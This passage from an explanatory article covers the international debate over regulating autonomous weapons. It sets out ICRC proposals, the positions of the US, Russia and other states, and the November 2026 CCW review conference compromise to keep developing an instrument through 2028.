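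This would have odd results. An autonomous drone could lawfully destroy a tank with four soldiers inside, but could not attack one of those soldiers on foot. An army facing infantry would also have to keep a person involved in every attack, even in a trench where there had been no civilians for years. That would be a considerable sacrifice for a country that has too few soldiers and whose enemy jams its radios. Ukraine was nevertheless among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, according to LB.ua.

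The ICRC proposes human supervision of all other autonomous weapons, and limits on where, for how long and against what an army may use them. Its *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) would restrict their targets to military objectives "by nature", such as military radars and armoured vehicles. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military objective only because of its use, so a person would have to decide to attack it.

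Under these rules, an army could keep its teleoperated and human-approved humanoids but would have to give up the rifle-carrying one that selects its own targets. That robot would be banned however well it performed in tests, whereas the American directive might allow it if it performed well enough. A Harpy would remain lawful within limits. Those limits would need to address radars on school roofs, because a strike on a radar there could harm the children below.

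### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also expected the advantages of such weapons to reduce harm. Its delegate said that human control is important but that each state should decide how to exercise it. India warned against stigmatizing new technologies, asked for more time to deliberate, and said that states "inhabit different security realities".

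The American position was closer to Schmitt's than to Russia's flat refusal. The US delegate praised the group's work on human judgement and asked for several more years to clarify how existing rules apply. The delegate also suggested specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about what each country does in practice. In a short statement, Israel stressed that the text did not prejudge the nature of any agreement.

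The view that existing law is enough has a sound basis, because the rules for attacks already cover any weapon, including one nobody has invented. Schmitt warned that a ban might rule out less harmful weapons, and a treaty might do the same. A government willing to break the existing rules may also break a treaty.

But the states that hold this view disagree about what existing law requires. Turkey disputes that the rules in the September text are settled customary law, and the United States itself listed the application of existing rules as unresolved. Austria feared "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The ICRC also argues that common rules would help developers know what they may build and avoid expensive redesigns.

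Both positions are hard to enforce, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot see whether a humanoid's software requires human approval for an attack. The deleted traceability requirement would have helped, since investigators could have used records of each attack to establish who or what chose the target. Such records would not, however, prevent a state from secretly preparing a mode in which the robot chooses its own targets.

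Singapore's objection to moving fast was more political. It acknowledged that many regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, but argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states that develop these weapons did not join.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the week, and Khaama Press, citing Reuters, put the number at around 100. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

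Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, NPR reported. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian procedural objections. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines.

Delegates reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will continue meeting in 2027 and 2028 to produce an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. According to Anews, the group is to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or take some other form.

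The delegations argued partly over which verb to use. Some would not accept "negotiate", according to the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. They settled on "develop" according to that article, but on "elaborate" according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

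The compromise is closer to the middle than some reactions suggest. The United States did not get its five years or a commitment to voluntary guidelines, and the seven states did not get a negotiation or a commitment to a treaty. The group, which previously had to list the elements of an instrument, now has to produce one, though campaigners can fairly say that nobody has to accept it.

Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. She told reporters that the path to one was "still open", according to Anews. She was also disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the review conference from examining how states comply with the convention's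 existing rules.

The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year". Stop Killer Robots also objected that organizations like itself had been shut out of many of the discussions.

The campaigners' main worry is speed. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that Guterres and Spoljaric had renewed their appeal in August because the risks had "intensified". Anna Hehir, also of the Future of Life Institute, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some autonomous weapons. A treaty binds states, so it would not stop such people directly, but it could oblige governments to control sales.

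Some of the evidence that autonomous weapons urgently need rules is about other weapons. NPR reported a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but it said humans still remotely controlled the drones used there, in Ukraine and in Gaza. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of those attacks, which would remain subject to the existing law against targeting civilians.

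### Consensus, or a treaty without the major powers

Even with the word "negotiate", every member would still have had a veto, because decisions require consensus. Russia or the United States could have negotiated for two years and then rejected the result, and they can do the same in 2028.

Before the conference began, Stop Killer Robots had identified the General Assembly as an alternative, where a majority could open negotiations that no single state could block. The Assembly did this for the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Russia called any other forum counterproductive, and South Africa, which wanted negotiations, warned against moving them outside the convention. Panama doubted the value of repeating the same discussions and proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if it had no negotiating mandate.

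Campaigners prefer the example of anti-personnel mines. In 1996, the parties to the CCW agreed on restrictions that many governments thought too weak. The following year, Canada and others negotiated a ban outside the convention, and most countries joined it. The ban held for a long time even without the United States, Russia and China. But in 2025, with Russia at war nearby, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave it.
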